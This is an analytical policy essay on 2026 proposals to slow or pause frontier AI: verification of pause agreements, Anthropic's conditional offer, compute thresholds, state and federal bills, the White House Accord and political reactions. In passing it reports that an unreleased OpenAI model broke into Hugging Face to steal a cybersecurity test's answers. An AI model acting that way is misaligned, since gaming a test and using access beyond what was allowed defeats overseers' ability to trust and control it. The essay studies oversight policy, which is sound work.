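The example makes agreement look easier than it is, partly because it assumes that a cheater gains nothing before the other side notices. If the cheater races alone for half the period, it gets 2.5 even if caught, and q must be at least two thirds. If detection takes more than two thirds of the period, even certain detection won't deter cheating. The example also leaves out false accusations. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 20 percent of the time and the agreement then collapses, honesty is worth only 2.6, and q must be at least about 47 percent.

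The payoff from racing alone may also grow. If it were 10 instead of 4, q would have to be about 78 percent. A trigger fires when models are becoming unusually powerful, so the temptation to cheat may be greatest just when the promise takes effect. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a similar problem with a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A government can "tie its hands" by making a public pledge that it would suffer for breaking. But if powerful AI offered an enormous advantage, an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had that advantage, then accept the damage to its reputation. Patell and Guest add that leaders and their aims change, so a sincere promise from one government may not reassure anybody about the next.

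One omission works in the other direction, because both parties may believe that uncontrolled AI would harm its builder too. If that belief lowered the value of racing alone to 2, neither would want to cheat on a partner that slowed. Each would still fear slowing alone, but would do better to slow if it was at least 50 percent sure that the other would too. Rivals who shared this view of the danger would therefore need less inspection.

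### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to be one of the parties. *When AI builds itself*, the document behind the company's call for an option to slow or pause, gave evidence that AI was moving towards designing its own successors, though the company didn't think it had got there yet. On a fixed test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models improved from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Its best model picked a better next step than human researchers 64 percent of the time at points where the researchers had gone astray, but the models did better only about 20 percent of the time where the researchers had chosen well.

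Quartz reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the document, told CNN that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if there were systems for verifying a slowdown and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less and would mainly change who was in front. Sacks later dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, which was roughly the step that Anthropic had already called inadequate.

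Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals do is weaker than it sounds, because every company could make the same promise and keep it while they all raced. Either one company has to move first or they all have to start together. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted in June that nobody else had agreed to join. By September, Karpf reported, Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan for pacing, but that doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Anthropic also observed that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of these itself. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wanted to slow down, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier willingness to pause if others did.

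Anthropic acknowledged that checking would be hard. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and whoever continues in secret might gain the lead. As evidence that rivals can check on each other, it cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a comparable job inside AI companies, if rival governments admitted them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. That is fair, although the two-party example suggests that quick inspection could be useful even if it was far from perfect.

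### Slowing by the length of a lead

Amodei would begin with coordination among companies in democratic countries and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that without the second step, democracies can slow only by the length of their lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead, as Finke estimated, and stop completely while Chinese companies carry on as before. China catches up after seven months, and the Americans have given up seven months of progress. If they cut their speed in half instead, the slowdown can last 14 months before China catches up, but they still give up only seven months of progress.

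Amodei hoped that slowing might give alignment work "an extra year or two", which is more than a seven-month lead allows. One way to get that time is to lengthen the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company projects a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes gaps in its controls on chips and cloud access and cracks down on distillation. The United States hasn't fully adopted these policies, and Anthropic would benefit from them.

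Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan settles who moves first, but the United States would use up part of its lead before knowing whether China would respond.

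The seven-month calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed. *America First* questions whether China would overtake a United States that slowed alone, arguing that only America can produce a frontier model. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rely on American ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If followers learn partly by copying the leader, they will slow somewhat when the leader does. But the strong results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 make it risky to assume that they would stop.

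Lengthening the US lead could also make negotiation harder. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that believes chip controls are meant to keep it permanently weaker may see little reason to admit inspectors. The United States could instead offer to ease the controls in exchange for a slowdown, but Amodei wants to keep them in place while pursuing talks.

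### A conditional treaty

In late 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with a trigger that rivals would share from the start. It builds on the automatic policies that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommended. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes in several countries would decide what counted as too close. Developers could continue to work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, and on more general ones if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure taken from nuclear safety.

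To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that a system fails no more than once in 50,000 years on average, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. The world's nuclear power plants have accumulated only around 20,000 years of operation. Nuclear engineers can estimate such small risks by studying how individual parts fail. Nobody has a comparably tested method for AI, so the reliability of any such estimate would depend on the argument used to support it.

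The treaty was written in the expectation that signatories would have an interest in verifying one another's compliance. They probably would, but a country that wants to inspect its rival may still refuse to be inspected. The signatories would also have to decide whose model sets off the halt. If everyone stops when the first model gets too close to the dangerous capability, the leader keeps its lead. If each country stops only when its own model gets that close, the country behind can catch up before it has to stop. An American negotiator would presumably prefer the first rule and a Chinese negotiator the second, even if they agreed completely about the capability itself.

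The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues for a broader arrangement, with a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. This would answer the complaint that one side wrote the rules, but more parties would have to agree on them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments agreed to something much more modest in September 2026. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed nearly identical terms but called the technology AI (both statements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in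 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The two presidents also differed on the danger of AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. They confirmed they would meet twice more that year, at international summits in China and the United States.

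None of the reported September terms names a capability threshold, a limit on training or a right to inspect. The incident channel could eventually help with a shared trigger, since a government that learned of a rival's loss of control would have a reason to call for a halt. But the channel is for incidents that have already happened, and the reported terms don't commit either government to slowing down after one.

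## Who judges the trigger and who enforces it

Before joining a shared halt, a government would have to accept someone's finding that a model had crossed the threshold. The United States has not yet settled whether the company that built the model, an outside evaluator, a regulator or the legislature should make that finding about American companies. Policymakers mostly avoided the choice in the first rules by counting the operations used to train a model, which takes little judgment.

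### Compute thresholds in the first rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had passed the main threshold, and the order only required companies to report information, not to stop. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Karnofsky feared roughly the same fate for a pause imposed by executive order.

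SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have attached heavier duties to the same threshold. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have judged that risk first. Auditors would have checked each year whether the developer was following the law, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

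Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. The first objection is a fair criticism of using computation to measure danger, though it was also a reason to add capability tests to the bill.

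The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold and can change the threshold as technology develops. This answers part of Newsom's objection, because the amount of computation determines only who has to argue first. But it also gives a company that distrusts the Commission less protection than a fixed limit would.

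### What the laws in force require

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It keeps the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold, but uses it mainly to decide who must disclose information. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its August revenue.

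SB 53 can give some legal force to a pause trigger that a company has written, though it sets none of its own. A company would break the law if it ignored a promise to halt in its published framework, but it could legally delete the promise if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing a pause commitment as Anthropic did in February.

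New York's legislature went further with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) accurately groups both laws under "transparency legislation".

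The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a pause trigger. A company that signs it must define levels of systemic risk, mainly by capability, and decide which are acceptable. It may continue to develop or sell a model only while the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk, which may mean withdrawing the model. The company makes the first judgment about whether a model's risk is acceptable, but it must send its reasoning to the Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion.

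### The bills in Congress

The oldest of the main federal proposals comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Their 2025 bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, and could not release a covered model without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

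But a developer would not have to pass the tests. The energy secretary would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight, and Congress would decide how to act on the proposal. The bill therefore requires companies to produce evidence but leaves the threshold to be set later. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

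The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The bill Obernolte introduced in July required risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

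*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

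The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would give the government more of the judging and enforcing. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

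It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing. Under it, CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computation would be fairly easy to inspect, but limits on capability growth would be much harder to apply, as the dispute over METR's estimate shows.

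The table shows what each federal proposal would measure, who would judge, what the government could do, and what would let a company proceed.

| Proposal | Indicator | Judge | Response | What lets a company proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests; Congress decides later | No release without taking part; daily fines | Taking part in the programme |
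| FRONTIER (revised) | Outside evaluations | Commerce regulator | Power to block dangerous models | No block from the regulator |
| MONITOR | Outside evaluations | Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Approval |
| SAFE AI | Government tests; growth in capabilities or inputs | Embedded government evaluators, CAISI and the commerce secretary | Block on release, limits on growth, emergency stop | Meeting federal standards and limits |

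Under the three newer bills, officials would examine a model and then judge whether it is too dangerous. Congress would therefore be agreeing in advance more on who decides than on a threshold. This is easier to write into law and adapts better to new dangers, but it gives up much of what supporters wanted from a trigger. When a model arrived, people who disagree about AI risk would still have to argue about both its danger and the officials judging it.

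Timing is another problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power would start almost at once. The bill will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

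A state may act before the federal government does. On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If federal law set only a minimum, a company could satisfy the federal body that judges the trigger and still have to stop in California.

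### Amodei's speed limit

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. He also wanted limits on the rate of progress but didn't say what they should be.

His November essay offers two more definite limits. Amodei proposed a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, explains that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could then block internal training as well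 as public release, so the rule could have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted one of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

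The same wait slows a company more as its research gets faster. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build a new model with the help of the last one. If the wait adds its full length to each cycle, 14 days makes the cycle 8 percent longer and 90 days makes it 50 percent longer. If AI cuts the 180 days to 10, a 14-day wait makes the cycle more than twice as long, and a 90-day wait makes it ten times as long. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But a long wait would cause little delay while progress was slow, and once it was fast, would prevent dozens of generations of self-improvement in a single year.

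The speed limit also has an unusually clear end, because the wait is over on a known date and nobody has to agree that the model is safe. That makes it easier to accept than an open-ended pause, but it would also let a company proceed with a model that still worried everyone who had examined it. Somebody would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and what counts as safety work. A company could try to avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, and a better way to supervise training may also make models more capable. A regulator who saw only finished products couldn't check either decision, but an embedded evaluator could.

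For the fifth principle, Johnson reports, Amodei considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but preferred stopping training or deployment when safeguards lag behind. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*, quotes him as saying that the law should block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He suggested that Congress could let the federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted. His proposal includes a response, a judge and a way to end the pause, but does not set the capability level that would trigger it.

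Amodei's proposals should also be read alongside what his company has circulated privately. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked Anthropic draft from October as much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The November principles are stricter than that criticism suggests, but Congress will have to see whether Anthropic lobbies for them when they appear in a bill.

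### The White House Accord

The most widely accepted arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves most of the judging to companies. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

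The Accord covers training as well as deployment and requires companies to fix the problems they find, but it sets no capability level at which work must stop. It is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. This gives the third layer a deadline, but auditors who find a dangerous model can still report it only to the company that hired them.

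### Who could distrust each judge

A company knows its model best and can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. But it loses money if it decides that its model has crossed the threshold, and it can change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its RSP. Rivals also have reason to distrust a company's finding that its model is below the threshold, because they can't tell whether the model is safer or the test was weaker.

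Outside evaluators have less at stake, but companies usually choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for still depending on companies' own tests or on vendors that companies select. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the evaluators inside Anthropic. Sacks already considers METR too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, and Accenture, a consulting firm, has a large partnership to bring Claude to its clients.

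The banking precedent is also less reassuring than Amodei's comparison suggests. In 2014, Carmen Segarra, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings of colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs, the bank they supervised. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, making them less financially dependent on the companies they assess. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may still come to share the staff's view of the risks.

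A regulator can force a company to let inspectors in, but people may fear that the industry or the president will influence the regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the oversight bodies that three chief executives prefer. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants something like FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it under federal supervision, and its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman wants a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would use access to markets and frontier models as leverage.

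Each oversight model has a known weakness. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. If the AI industry funded a self-regulator like FINRA, the largest companies would probably provide most of the money, which would worry the startups it judged. China would have little reason to accept findings from a US-led forum.

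Political control is a separate worry. The president can fire the commerce secretary, so putting the regulator in the Commerce Department gives the White House considerable influence over a decision to stop a company. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules*), but the department will stay under Trump.

Congress has the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, but it is badly suited to judging individual models because most members couldn't evaluate the tests and it legislates slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't overturn an executive decision by itself. If a president's regulator cleared a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass a law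 to reverse that decision, probably over the same president's veto.

These objections apply to different parts of the decision, so dividing the work would help. Congress could set the threshold, evaluators paid from a common fund could test whether a model has reached it, and a regulator could order the halt, subject to appeal in court. The base-closure commissions worked partly because politicians couldn't change the list one base at a time. But the extra steps would add delay, and everyone involved would still need access to the model.

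Whoever decides must also be able to carry out the decision. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. A court order could then take effect quickly on models that a company runs itself, but it would do little about a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

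### Restrictions without a published rule

The Trump administration has already restricted frontier models without any of these laws. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks led the administration to intervene twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) also mentions that the government pulled Fable 5 in June.

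The official policy that month was much milder. Trump had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. By December, though, Hashim and colleagues thought Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

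Companies and the public also can't see the standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed its testing framework in August but did not release it. An official may have had excellent reasons for holding back Fable or GPT-5.6, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies faced the same test or whether a third company's model would also have failed it. Restrictions on both leading companies are only weak evidence against favouritism, since the terms and length of the delays also matter.

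A published standard would have made both cases easier to defend. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one such standard. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The government could still keep the most sensitive test questions secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. Critics could then at least ask which level a model had reached and whether rival models had to meet the same requirements.

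The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a harder case, because it arose from a dispute over contract terms, not from a dangerous capability. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

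Any company that trains and updates its models can influence them. If the government had published that standard beforehand and applied it evenly, it would have had to explain why Anthropic's competitors met it. A published capability threshold wouldn't have restrained officials here, because they were using procurement powers. The lawsuits provided a check, but the first of these rulings came about six months after the designation, which is a long time for a company to lose government business, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

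Congress could leave less room for favouritism by allowing officials to restrict a model for safety reasons only under the published standard. But a narrow rule may leave the government unable to act on a danger that nobody listed. Hashim raised this objection to Anthropic's leaked draft, arguing that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by leaving officials some discretion. To keep officials from using such a power to bypass the standard, Congress could make each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless the government shows a court that the model meets a published definition of danger.

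## How Republicans, Democrats and the public received slowdown proposals in 2026

Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so Congress will probably grant a power to halt frontier models only if members of both parties want it. Supporters of capability thresholds expect the parties to agree more easily if they first settle on the capability level that would trigger a halt. The events of 2026 are a poor test of this, because no prominent proposal had Republicans and Democrats name such a level in advance. They are better evidence of how people react without that agreement, and of whether opponents attack the rule or the person proposing it.

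### The July statement and the first objections

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures and had more than 1,200 a day later. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The signers asked only for the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

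Even this modest request, which contained no capability threshold, met strong objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Other critics suspected the largest companies of trying to keep out competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed the statement, complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

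The signers could point to OpenAI's disclosure, days earlier, that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Because OpenAI had published that threshold, these experts could cite a standard that didn't depend on their own credibility. But they were already worried about AI, and OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the models met the threshold, so there is little sign that the threshold persuaded anyone new.

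Leading Democrats were reluctant to go further than the signers. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one of nearly 20 possible presidential candidates directly answered a question about Sanders's call to stop building machines that people can't control. Two Democratic senators had already attacked Sanders's March proposal for a moratorium on data centres. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, Mark Warner of Virginia called the approach "idiocy" because China would move faster, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First".

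### A resignation and three endorsements

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Several researchers at leading companies supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but thought the risk from present models was low. That view is a good reason to want a capability threshold that triggers a slowdown, since it places the danger in models that don't exist yet. The public argument, however, was mostly about whether to believe the warning.

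Amodei called for a slowdown that same week, and on September 12 Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the appeal. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) described the supporters as rival technology leaders. Their support is some evidence against the charge that the plan simply favoured Anthropic, because Musk and Altman did not want to help a competitor. It isn't evidence against Sacks's charge that the companies wanted a cartel, because a cartel also requires its members to agree.

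The endorsements also didn't commit anyone to slowing down on a given date or after a given test result. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for pacing and then released new models by September 23. Neither company had published a condition for slowing down under the new plan, so even if the releases were safe, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were consistent with the plan.

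### Congress and the White House

Republican leaders in Congress mostly opposed a slowdown, though not all for the same reason. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

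Other Republicans were working with Democrats on legislation. Hawley wanted to put "a little more process" around tests the administration was already running informally. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was drafting a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Solender reports that Ted Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee if Democrats won the House. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders appeared at the same event for what its organisers called "pro-human" AI.

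Democrats had no common plan either. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, pointed to Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act, but some Democrats disliked the bill because it would override state laws. The parties were more clearly divided on pauses, since the lawmakers leading the calls for one were Democrats or, like Sanders, caucused with them.

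Two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed too, but told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

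Sacks had attacked Amodei's plan, yet praised an Accord that also calls for outside evaluators. The Accord had a different sponsor, but it is also voluntary and doesn't slow anyone down. Sacks had objected to new legal powers and to coordination between companies, not to companies policing themselves. Nobody can tell whether the sponsor, the lack of legal force or the lack of a slowdown won his support.

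### The midterm campaign and its aftermath

Democrats entered the November elections with an advantage on AI, but its apparent size depended on how the question was asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 percent of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, and 29 percent chose the Republicans. In an AP-NORC survey of all adults, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which may explain much of the gap between the two polls.

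Quinnipiac also reported that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but that doesn't mean AI decided the election. The Democrats' lead in the House race was 11 points in Quinnipiac's September 10 poll, just before Amodei's essay, and 12 points in its September 29 poll. They led by more on health care (24 points) than on AI (13 points).

The campaign was as much about data centres as about dangerous models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion, and that voters were worried about electricity prices and jobs. Some candidates combined the issues. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the House in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data centres. But voters who oppose a nearby data centre may not have an opinion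 on when OpenAI should stop training models.

After the Democrats won both chambers, Slotkin asked for an immediate pause and a bipartisan committee. Popli quotes her as saying in the same interview that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". Such complaints are normal after an election, but they make a pause easier to dismiss as a Democratic cause. Meanwhile, two Democrats and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, prepared to launch a House caucus on AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes a founder of the caucus, George Whitesides of California, who called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one.

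Suspicion of the companies crossed party lines. When Amodei promised to campaign for strong state and federal rules, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, answered that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. Massie also wanted someone to restrain the industry.

### What opponents attacked

The table compares the main proposals. A rule counts as a trigger only if the proposal specified a level that would set off a response.

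| Proposal | Named a trigger? | Political backers | What critics mainly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No | Neither party; Lieu linked it to his kill-switch bill | Signers' motives; China |
| Amodei's essay, September | No | Neither party | Amodei's motives; China |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Compute for the pause; listed abilities for the ban | An independent and a Democrat | China; lost innovation |
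| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compute for testing; no level for a halt | One senator from each party | Need for new federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | No level for a halt | One House member from each party | Override of state laws |
| White House Accord | No | Trump | Limited scope |
| Amodei's plan, November | Capability thresholds, with no level set | Neither party | Amodei's motives; cost to small firms |
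| Slotkin's pause, December | No | A Democrat | China; lost innovation |

Critics questioned motives most often when a company or its employees proposed a slowdown. When politicians proposed a pause, critics talked more about its consequences, especially for competition with China. This supports the idea that a slowdown would get a fairer hearing if it didn't come from a chief executive. It lends less support to capability thresholds, because a senator's proposal can avoid suspicion of commercial motives without including a threshold.

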